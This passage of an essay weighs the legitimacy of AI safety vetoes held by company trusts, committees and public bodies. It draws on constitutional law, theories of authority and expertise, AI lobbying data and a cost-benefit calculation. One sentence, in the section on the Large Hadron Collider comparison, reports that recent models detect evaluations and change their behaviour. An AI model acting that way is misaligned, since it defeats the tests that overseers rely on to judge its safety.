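American constitutional law limits when the government can give public power to private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let part of the coal industry regulate the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed with more than half of the miners on maximum working hours, their agreement bound everyone. Similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. A producer who rejected the rules faced a tax penalty and could not sell coal to the federal government.

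The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the law gave power to private businesses, whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors, rather than to officials, who are presumably disinterested. The Court also held that Congress could not regulate mining in this way at all. It later abandoned that view, but the rule against private delegation survives.

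The private nondelegation doctrine does not prevent private groups from helping an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that in 1940 the Supreme Court approved a revised coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2025 the Court allowed a private corporation to help run a telecommunications fund. The corporation's recommendations needed an agency's approval, and the Court said that this approval was enough "regardless of how freely given".

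Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Congress can give enforcement powers to a private body. Congress has authorized a private corporation to investigate and fine people in the horseracing industry, and the Federal Trade Commission can reverse its penalties afterwards. One court held that this review came too late, because a penalty normally takes effect immediately and the threat of one may push people to settle. Another found the review sufficient. As of early September 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to hear the cases.

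None of this affects Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee, because the federal government gave them no power over anyone else. It could affect Amodei's proposal for licensed private testers. If a tester only reported its results and an agency decided whether to block the model, the arrangement would resemble the revised coal law. If a failed test blocked the model automatically, it would be more like the horseracing cases. If the largest AI companies also controlled the tester, it would closely resemble *Carter*. A law could pass the constitutional test and still add little to the tester's normative legitimacy, because an agency that approved every recommendation without reading it would satisfy the Court.

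### The September 2026 lawsuit over an AI slowdown

AI companies might try to do by agreement what the coal producers did by law. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. The plaintiffs say the coordination mostly happened on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

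The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work.

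The case may be weak, because executives can publicly support the same idea without having made an agreement. But the plaintiffs' distinction between halting alone and halting together is sensible. When one company halts its own model, customers can go elsewhere, but if the four companies halt together, they decide without authorization for nearly everyone who wants an advanced model. A private veto becomes more effective as it covers more of the industry, and it also needs a public mandate more.

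### Whether the attorneys general gave OpenAI's committee a mandate

OpenAI's committee has a better claim to a public mandate than Anthropic's trust, because its power to halt models is part of the agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit under Delaware law, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity".

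Someone who represents humanity in this sense is more like a guardian than an elected representative. A guardian may protect a child's interests in court, but the child did not choose the guardian and can't dismiss her. People outside Delaware are in much the same position with respect to its attorney general. She was also reviewing a corporate reorganization and negotiating the conditions for allowing it. No legislature had debated how much risk from AI was acceptable, and the agreement leaves that decision to the committee.

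The agreements make OpenAI's self-binding more credible because two public officials can now object if it weakens the committee. The Delaware official must also receive advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance. The committee therefore has a mandate to hold OpenAI to its stated mission, but not a public mandate to decide what risks everyone should bear.

### People whom no legislature represents

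Even an act of Congress would not give foreigners a say. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, dealt with a similar problem when they asked what could give bodies such as the World Trade Organization the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject three simple answers:

- **The consent of states.** Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to consent would also give tyrannies a veto.
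- **The consent of democratic states.** A weak democracy may be unable to afford to stay out, so its consent is hardly voluntary. Voters also have little influence over distant international officials, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners.
- **Global democracy.** The world has no common legislature, and no global public that is used to debating its affairs together.

"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes a "Complex Standard" for judging whether such an institution is legitimate. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should normally give the institution their continuing consent. The institution should not persist in violating basic human rights, and it should follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. It should also provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy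 weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It should give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge its goals and whom it answers to. An institution may fall short on some of these points and still be legitimate, especially if the alternatives are bad.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that governments create together, so their standard fits the proposed international limit on AI training best. It would require a coalition led by the United States and China to get the consent of many democracies besides the United States. The limit might not work without China, but under this standard the consent of an undemocratic government could not make the coalition legitimate.

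The standard can be extended to private bodies. Anthropic's trust would do poorly on consent, since no government has consented to it. Its defenders could still argue that it is better than leaving everything to the company's executives. That argument would weaken if a competent public agency became a realistic alternative, so a private veto that is defensible now might not stay defensible.

A lack of public information would be another weakness. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it, so buyers can reasonably assume that something is wrong. Buchanan and Keohane allow for exceptions, and an agency may have good reason to keep a test secret if publishing it would help attackers. It is harder to think of a good reason to hide who can overrule Anthropic's trustees, but the agreement that specifies this was still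 unpublished in October 2026.

Accountability helps only if it is to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. Similarly, answering only to a company's founders would make trustees accountable, but no more legitimate to a Nigerian exposed to the company's models. The standard would require some way for her, or an organization that shared her concerns, to argue that the trustees should answer to other people too.

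Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, later applied self-binding to relations between countries. They proposed supplementing the UN Security Council with arrangements under which a state agrees in advance to outside intervention. Countries with AI companies could sign a similar treaty letting foreign inspectors stop training runs on their territory. Each signatory would have consented to giving up some freedom, and inspectors who only measured computing power would have little of the discretion that worries Waldron. People in countries that had not signed would be safer too, but they would have had no say in how much risk the treaty allowed.

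## Protecting people the political process leaves out

Foreigners and people not yet born cannot vote in the elections that influence whether anyone prevents an AI catastrophe. Under one theory in American constitutional law, unelected judges may overrule a legislature when the political process has failed by leaving groups out. A defender of AI safety vetoes can use this theory to answer the majoritarian objection without claiming that anyone consented.

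### Footnote four and Ely's theory

In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", which is skim milk mixed with non-dairy fat. According to the National Constitution Center, a company charged under the law argued that Congress had passed it to protect established milk producers. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) because it was rationally related to public health.

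The case is famous for its fourth footnote, in which Justice Harlan Stone suggested that courts might trust legislatures less on three kinds of law. The first kind appears to violate a specific prohibition in the Constitution. The second restricts the political processes, such as voting, that people normally use to get bad laws repealed. The third is aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", whom ordinary politics might fail to protect because of prejudice.

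John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a general theory, known as representation-reinforcement, in his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely, 1978), an article written as part of that book, argues that a democracy can malfunction in two ways. The people in power may block the channels of political change to stay in power. Or a majority may keep favoring itself at the expense of a minority whose support it does not need, even though everyone can vote.

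Many American states once had electoral districts with very unequal populations, which let a minority of voters control the legislature. Legislators who owed their seats to this system had little reason to change it. The Supreme Court made them change it in the 1960s, and Ely thought the Court was right. Judges are well placed to correct such failures because they do not have to worry about reelection.

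But being outsiders does not give judges special knowledge of what the public values, so Ely did not want them to impose their own values. He compared a judge to a referee, who penalizes fouls but does not disallow a goal just because the other team deserved to win. He also thought that constitutions should mostly avoid locking in particular values. The United States, for example, banned alcohol in its Constitution in 1919 and repealed the ban 14 years later.

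Ely's theory also covers people who have no vote at all. In the eighteenth century, British politicians told the American colonists that Parliament "virtually" represented them, just as it represented Manchester, which also elected no members. Daniel Dulany of Maryland replied that a tax that hurt people in Manchester would also hurt English voters, whereas a tax on America might not affect any of them. Ely took from this reply that virtual representation protects outsiders fairly well if the law ties their interests to those of voters. For example, an American state may not tax goods from other states more heavily than its own, so local producers who oppose high taxes also protect producers in other states.

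### The argument applied to AI

Ely was writing about courts and legislatures. A similar argument for AI safety bodies has five steps:

1. Foreigners and future people would bear much of the harm from an AI catastrophe, but they cannot vote for the legislature that might prevent it.
2. A well-funded industry can stop voters from getting the regulation they want.
3. Some AI systems could help people in power to stay there.
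4. An outside body may step in when the political process fails in ways like these.
5. A safety body that guards against these harms therefore repairs democracy and does not displace it.

The first premise is largely true. Wells (2014), in *Votes for the future*, points out that foreigners can at least ask their own governments to protest, or write articles in the newspapers of the country that is harming them. Future people can do neither. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, explains that democracies tend to neglect future people because voters prefer benefits that come soon, and representatives respond to current voters and want to show results before their terms end. Thompson calls this bias "presentism".

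The third premise is also plausible. A government could use AI to monitor its critics, or to replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an unlawful order. Officials who would benefit from these uses should not be the ones to decide whether to allow them.

In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal (2022) applies Ely's theory to discrimination by AI, but not to catastrophe. Katyal describes a woman with severe disabilities in West Virginia whose annual Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. A court ruled in her favor, partly because nobody had explained how the algorithm worked. The woman could bring her own case, but a body that claims to protect future people has no identifiable person to consult.

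### Whether the industry can block regulation

The second premise is harder to establish. AI companies do spend a lot on lobbying in Washington. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, gives figures for four companies in the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending for the third quarter, which was the highest of any large technology company.

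| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the industry's spending rose sharply again in the third quarter, as regulation became more likely. But these totals also cover subjects such as data centers, and they do not show what each company asked for. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for binding rules, so it would be a mistake to assume that all of its lobbying was meant to block them.

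The companies' backers also spend on elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) says in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

The largest network is Leading the Future, and a rival network, Public First, supports regulation. The two spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one losing candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and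 a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. If so, voters could not easily find out who was trying to persuade them.

However, the money did not buy control of Congress. Sledge's (2026) original investigation, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, and their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

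The evidence shows that the industry can make it politically risky to support regulation, but not that it can prevent regulation. Bores's defeat may have frightened other legislators, although he said the industry's spending had drawn attention to AI.

Even if the industry could block regulation, a private safety body would be a strange remedy. Much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, so OpenAI's safety committee would be correcting a political failure that people close to the company had paid for. Limiting the spending or making its sources public would be a more direct remedy.

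### Three vetoes

How much Ely's theory supports a veto depends on what the safety body wants to stop. Suppose a company is about to sell a governing party a system that finds opposition voters and invents reasons to remove them from the electoral roll. Ely's theory clearly supports a veto here, because the voters could not punish the government at an election that the system would help to decide. The safety body could stop the sale without having any opinion about who should govern.

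The case would be harder if the system only wrote persuasive campaign messages, because persuading people is a normal part of politics. A body that blocked the system because it helped a party its members opposed would interfere in the election.

Suppose an American company plans a training run that some experts think has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction, while others think the chance is close to zero. Foreigners have no vote on whether to allow it, but American voters would die too if it went wrong. Dulany's complaint about British taxes therefore has less force here. It still has some, because Americans might get most of the profits and military advantages if the run succeeded, and so might accept a risk that foreigners would refuse.

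Voters' fear of their own deaths also partly protects future people. An elderly voter with an incurable disease might accept a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in return for a good chance of a cure. This could be a sensible gamble for her, but it leaves out the interests of everyone who might have lived later.

Ely's theory therefore supports this veto in part, because it gives a safety body a reason to halt the run until elected representatives have considered the people who cannot vote. Ely would leave it to the representatives to decide how much risk is acceptable. His theory also does not settle the experts' disagreement about the facts, because being an outsider does not make anyone better at estimating the chance of extinction.

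Finally, suppose a safe and lawful product would put half a million office workers out of work. The workers can vote, join unions and ask Congress for help. If Congress allows the product anyway, they have lost an ordinary political argument. Ely did not think a democracy was malfunctioning just because it reached a result that some people hated. Foreign workers in the same jobs have no vote, but American voters in those jobs share their interests. A safety body that blocked the product out of sympathy for the workers would be taking sides in a dispute that the political process had settled fairly.

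### Tribe's objection that process depends on values

In *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980), the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe argued that judges cannot repair the political process without relying on values of their own. Pickpockets, for example, are an unpopular minority that always loses in the legislature, yet nobody thinks courts should protect them as they protect Catholics. To explain the difference, a judge has to say that people have a right to practice their religion but no right to steal, and a theory about fair procedure cannot supply that judgment.

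Ely accepted that participation could be called a value, but he thought it was a suitable one for judges to enforce, because the Constitution is mostly about participation and enforcing it supports democracy. This is a reasonable defense of equal voting districts. It helps less in deciding who counts as a wronged minority, which was Tribe's main point.

The objection is especially serious for future people, because somebody first has to decide whether they count. If everyone dies in 2035, the people who would have lived in 2150 will never exist, so it is unclear whom the decision has wronged. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people several generations from now in the way that would entitle them to a say.

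Thompson discusses a related puzzle, the non-identity problem. Today's policies influence which people will meet and have children. A person born in 2150 could therefore rarely complain that a different policy would have been better for her, because under that policy she would probably not have been born. Thompson concludes that it may be necessary to represent something like the value of human flourishing instead of particular future people, and admits that this fits badly with ordinary ideas about representation.

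A safety body that acts to promote human flourishing relies on a value, as Tribe would expect. Nearly everyone shares this value to some extent, but people disagree about how much the living should give up for it. The case for protecting foreigners and today's children is simpler, because they already exist and cannot vote in American elections, and the children have most of their lives ahead of them.

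Thompson's own solution stays closer to Ely's. He wants the living to act as trustees of the democratic process, leaving future citizens at least as able to govern themselves as citizens are now, rather than to guess what future people will want and provide it. This principle favors stopping an AI system that could entrench a government for generations. It also counts against risking extinction, which would leave no future citizens to govern themselves, but it gives no threshold for how much risk is too much.

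### Ackerman's objection that diffuse groups are weaker

Bruce Ackerman, another constitutional scholar, thought that footnote four protects the wrong groups. *Beyond Carolene Products* (Ackerman, 1985) compares two minorities, each with 12 per cent of the population. Members of one live close together and belong to the same churches and unions, while those of the other are scattered and hardly know one another.

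The scattered group has a serious free-rider problem. All its members benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The compact group can overcome this more easily because its members identify strongly with the group, notice who fails to contribute, and already have leaders and ways of spreading news. They may also be numerous enough in some districts to decide who represents them in Congress. Ackerman therefore thought compact groups usually have an advantage once they can vote and organize freely, although extreme prejudice can cancel it.

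He also criticized the footnote for overlooking two easier cases, the political influence of wealth and majorities that cannot organize. AI policy may involve both. A few rich companies have a lot at stake and can easily coordinate their lobbying. Roughly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they are spread across the country and most care more about other issues. This strengthens the claim that politics fails the present majority on AI, though people who lose influence to an organized lobby can still vote.

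Future people are even worse off than Ackerman's scattered minority because they cannot organize at all. His objection does not weaken their claim to protection, since he was writing only about groups that already take part in politics. He put people barred from voting, such as resident foreigners, under the part of the footnote that protects political channels. A court can remedy that exclusion by opening elections to them, but no reform can let someone born in 2150 vote in 2026.

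Ackerman's measure of unfairness also fails for future people. He asks how often a group would win if it could bargain without its handicap, and the answer depends on the group's size. A minority of 12 per cent would win some of the time. If humanity survives long enough, future people will greatly outnumber the living, so on this test they would win every vote and the living would have no say. That is too much weight to give future people, but the test provides no way to set a lower one.

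### Which way their interests point

It is also unclear whether foreigners and future people would want a halt. Patients can die when a halt delays a medical model, so a Nigerian who lives far from any doctor may want the model released sooner than an American does. Future people would inherit whatever AI adds to knowledge and wealth, and they might never be born if a pandemic that AI could have prevented killed everyone. A halt at a careful company could also increase the danger if it allows a careless one to overtake it.

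Future people probably have less to lose from a short delay than the living do. Whether a cure arrives in 2027 or 2028 will hardly matter to someone born in 2150, but it will certainly matter to a patient dying in 2027. This suggests that future people would accept a halt of a few months if it made a catastrophe noticeably less likely. It supports a halt of several decades much less strongly, because that could deprive whole generations of the benefits.

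People on both sides can therefore claim to speak for future people, who cannot contradict them. American courts have had a similar problem even with groups that can speak for themselves. *Polarization, Victimization, and Judicial Review* argues that footnote four's approach has degenerated into a competition in which very different groups all claim to be treated unfairly in politics. A safety body that invoked future people would need to explain why those people would want this particular halt, and let others challenge the explanation.

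### Offices for future generations in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future people. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, headed by Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. Shoham could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in many areas, though not on defense or foreign policy. He had no formal veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, which gave him some leverage when the government was in a hurry. Some legislators complained about the commission's cost and his interference. When his term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and parliament abolished the commission in 2010.

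Hungary's parliament created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills, call on polluters to stop and take part in court cases. He handled hundreds of complaints, mostly about the environment. In 2012, under a new constitution, Hungary merged its specialized ombudsmen into a single office. A deputy there still represents future generations, but with less independence and weaker powers.

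Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations. Public bodies must follow these recommendations or explain publicly why they will not, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, which the Welsh first minister cancelled in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made.

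Israel's commissioner, who could delay legislation, lost his office after one term, while the Welsh office, which can only advise, outlasted its first commissioner. The three cases fit Thompson's prediction that representatives of the future are more likely to have too little power than too much, but they are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's change was part of a much wider overhaul of its institutions. Future people cannot defend an office that protects them, so it lasts only as long as living people tolerate it.

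The same would be true of an AI agency that halted models on behalf of future people. Congress could abolish it after the first expensive halt. A private body such as Anthropic's trust is harder for legislators to abolish, but that does not make it a better representative of future people. Ely quotes James Madison's warning about relying on a "self-appointed authority" to protect minorities. Madison thought that a power independent of society might side with an unjust majority, or turn against everyone. Trustees who choose their own successors might likewise stop caring about future people, who would have no way to replace them.

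Thompson adds that an expert commission lacks democratic legitimacy because its members neither answer to the people they represent nor resemble them. He thinks randomly chosen citizens would at least resemble them more closely. He suggests modeling the powers of a citizen body on those of the tribunes of ancient Rome, who defended the common people. The tribunes could veto laws and force the legislature to consider their own proposals. An AI safety body with similar powers could halt a training run and require Congress to vote on whether it should go ahead.

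## Better judgement and cheaper mistakes as grounds for a veto

A safety body might also justify its authority by the results of its decisions. Its members may judge the dangers of AI better than the people they overrule. Even if they don't, a second check may be worth having, because wrongly releasing a dangerous model can be much worse than wrongly delaying a safe one. Private bodies such as Anthropic's trust can use both arguments, because neither depends on a public vote.

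### Raz's test for authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out the two main conditions for this. The normal justification thesis requires that people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority's instructions than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The independence condition requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Choosing a husband fails the second condition, because a woman should make that choice herself even if a matchmaker might choose better.

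Company executives have a reason not to expose people to a serious risk of death, whether or not a safety body exists. Suppose OpenAI's executives would release three out of ten dangerous models if they relied on their own judgment, but only one if they always obeyed the company's safety committee. On Raz's account, the committee would probably have authority over them. It would keep that authority even when it stopped a safe model, because its instructions replace the executives' weighing of the reasons. If the executives obeyed only when they agreed, they would lose the benefit of the committee's better judgment.

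Raz's account is harder to apply to the public. A body that halts a model gives no instructions to a patient who hoped to use it. She goes without the model, and Raz's test doesn't settle whether she has a fair complaint.

It is also hard to know when a body passes the test. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) argues that obeying an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the original question. Patients can do this by comparing how many people each doctor cures, but nobody can compare safety bodies by the number of catastrophes they have prevented.

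### Brennan's council with a veto

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in his 2016 book *Against Democracy*. *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an excerpt published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes several versions, such as giving extra votes to better-informed citizens. The version closest to an AI safety body is the "epistocratic veto". An elected legislature would still have to pass every law, but a council with restricted membership could veto what it passed.

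Brennan argues that people should not have to live under the power of the incompetent, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. A council that can only veto decisions may protect people without ruling them. Similarly, executives who cannot tell whether a model is safe should perhaps not be free to release it, and a committee could stop them without taking over the company. This argument suits OpenAI's committee better than Anthropic's trustees, who choose most of the people in charge.

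Brennan admits that there is not yet enough evidence that epistocracy would work better than democracy, because nobody has tried its most promising forms. He also accepts Aristotle's objection to Plato's philosopher-kings, that real people are not wise or good enough for the job. An office with as much discretion as a philosopher-king's would attract people who wanted to abuse it, and a safety body with a mandate as broad as benefiting humanity might attract them too.

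### Estlund's reply that experts are not bosses

David Estlund, another philosopher, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he calls concluding that they should therefore be in charge the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

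Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that a justification for authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He excludes crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, but a mistaken view can still qualify. So even if the pope knows God's will, a government may not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

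In Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund used this requirement to reject extra votes for economists or college graduates. Reasonable citizens could doubt that the extra education leads to better decisions, and he thought their doubt was enough to rule out the extra votes, whether or not it was correct. Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish this disagreement about who the experts are from a "demographic objection" that even real experts may share a bias that worsens their decisions.

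Both objections apply to AI. Many safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried, so a reasonable person might suspect them of exaggerating the danger. She might suspect a company's researchers of understating it because they own shares in the company. Neither suspicion is crazy or vicious. A safety body that relied only on its members' expertise would therefore fail Estlund's test, even if its members did know best.

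Viehoff notes that critics doubt anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. Some people, for example, think it would be fine for AI to replace humanity. If their view qualifies, hardly any argument for preventing extinction could satisfy everyone, but excluding their view requires an explanation.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Expertise helps much more in judging how likely a model is to cause harm than in judging how much risk is acceptable. Viehoff explains that anyone can tell whether a shoemaker is good by trying on the shoes, but that people can only judge whether someone is good at moral questions by comparing her answers with their own. People who disagree about morality will therefore choose different experts, and no single expert can have authority over all of them.

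Viehoff allows an exception. If a democratic government has already imposed a duty to minimize the spread of infectious disease, its chief scientist may have authority over how people should do this. This suggests that a legislature could set the acceptable risk from AI and leave experts to judge whether a particular model exceeds it.

This division would still leave experts with some choices about values. If the test results are ambiguous, they must decide how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous, and that depends partly on how bad they think each kind of mistake would be. But elected representatives would make the largest choice about values. Philosophers such as Cristina Lafont, who object to blind deference, would want the public to be able to question the experts' decisions too.

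### How well experts judge the risk from AI

Experts' estimates of the risk differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk above 10 per cent within a decade.

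Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair warning, since there are no past cases of AI destroying a civilization from which to calculate a rate. The percentages reflect how worried people are after considering the arguments, and they can also depend on how the question is worded. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a survey in which researchers' median date for human-level AI ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on the wording.

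Experts may agree more about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

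Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI progress forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

This is some evidence that knowledge of AI helps. It also gives a reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, which may partly reflect an expectation of slower progress. But experts could be good at predicting what AI will be able to do and still be bad at predicting whether it will kill people. The company leaders' record is also awkward for defenders of safety bodies, because if skill at forecasting AI gave people the right to decide, those leaders would have a stronger claim than most of the outsiders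 who might overrule them.

### The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, asked five physicists to review the danger. They pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They estimated that cosmic rays had already caused as many of these collisions on Earth as about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programs would, without destroying the planet.

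This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Since old stars of these kinds still exist, the black holes either do not form or are harmless. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council then checked and endorsed the review.

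The reviewers published their reasoning, so other physicists could look for mistakes in it. But four of the five belonged to CERN's own theory group, and the outside committee could only advise. Two men sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the collider was safe.

A reassuring calculation may also contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. If physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, most of the risk comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

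Physics also could not determine how much risk was acceptable. For an earlier American collider, one group of physicists had calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth was at most one in 50 million, and considered this safe. With six billion people alive, a risk that large would amount to 120 expected deaths, as the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004, and few laboratories would run an experiment that they expected to kill that many people.

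AI experts have a harder job than the physicists did, because they cannot draw on billions of years of natural evidence. They rely mainly on tests of the model itself, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior. Without better evidence, it is difficult to show that a safety body's judgment is good enough to meet Raz's test.

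### Fallon's argument from unequal mistakes

A veto may be worthwhile even if its holders judge no better than anyone else. Fallon (2008) makes this argument in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, a reply to Waldron. He provisionally accepts Waldron's view that courts are no better than legislatures at deciding what rights people have. But he thinks violating a basic right is usually worse than protecting one too generously. If so, it makes sense to let either the legislature or the courts block a law that might violate one.

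American criminal juries work on the same principle. All twelve jurors in a federal trial must agree before they can convict, and each should vote to acquit unless the prosecution has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. A majority vote with a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts overall. Under the stricter rules, juries acquit more guilty people but convict fewer innocent ones, and most of us consider convicting an innocent person the worse mistake.

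Fallon's argument depends on four main assumptions, which have rough counterparts for AI.

| Fallon's assumption about courts | Counterpart for a safety body |
|---|---|
| Courts notice some threats to rights that legislators miss | The body notices some dangers that managers miss |
| Passing a law is more likely to violate basic rights than not passing one | Releasing a model is more likely to cause a catastrophe than withholding it |
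| Some rights deserve extra protection | Avoiding mass deaths deserves more weight than the ordinary benefits of a release |
| Wrongly blocked laws do less moral harm than the violations courts prevent | Wrong halts do less harm than the disasters the body prevents |

All four are open to challenge. In 1857, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories, so its veto protected a terrible injustice. Fallon also excludes cases where protecting one basic right too much means protecting another too little. A halt on a medical model may be such a case, because people may die whether the company releases the model or withholds it.

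### Two vetoes in numbers

Fallon admits that he has no formula for comparing the two kinds of mistake. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows what the comparison involves. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that a model is unsafe.
- b1 and b2 are the chances that management and the safety body, respectively, miss the danger in an unsafe model.
- a1 and a2 are the chances that management and the safety body, respectively, block a safe model.
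- L is the loss from a disaster, and C is the cost of a wrong halt.

The safety body makes a difference only to models that management would release. It prevents a disaster if management has missed a danger and the body notices it. It does harm if management has correctly cleared a safe model and the body blocks it. The veto therefore pays if

p × b1 × (1 − b2) × L > (1 − p) × (1 − a1) × a2 × C.

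Suppose that 1 per cent of models are unsafe, that management and the safety body each miss 30 per cent of unsafe models and block 10 per cent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are unsafe. Management misses 30 of these, and the body catches 21 of the 30. Management clears 8,910 of the 9,900 safe models, and the body wrongly halts 891 of them. The veto prevents 21 disasters but causes 891 wrong halts, so it is worth having if a disaster is more than about 42 times as bad as a wrong halt. If a wrong halt costs $5 billion, a disaster would have to cost more than about $212 billion.

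The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | The veto pays if L is more than about |
|---|---|
| None | 42 C |
| 10 per cent of models are unsafe | 4 C |
| 0.1 per cent of models are unsafe | 428 C |
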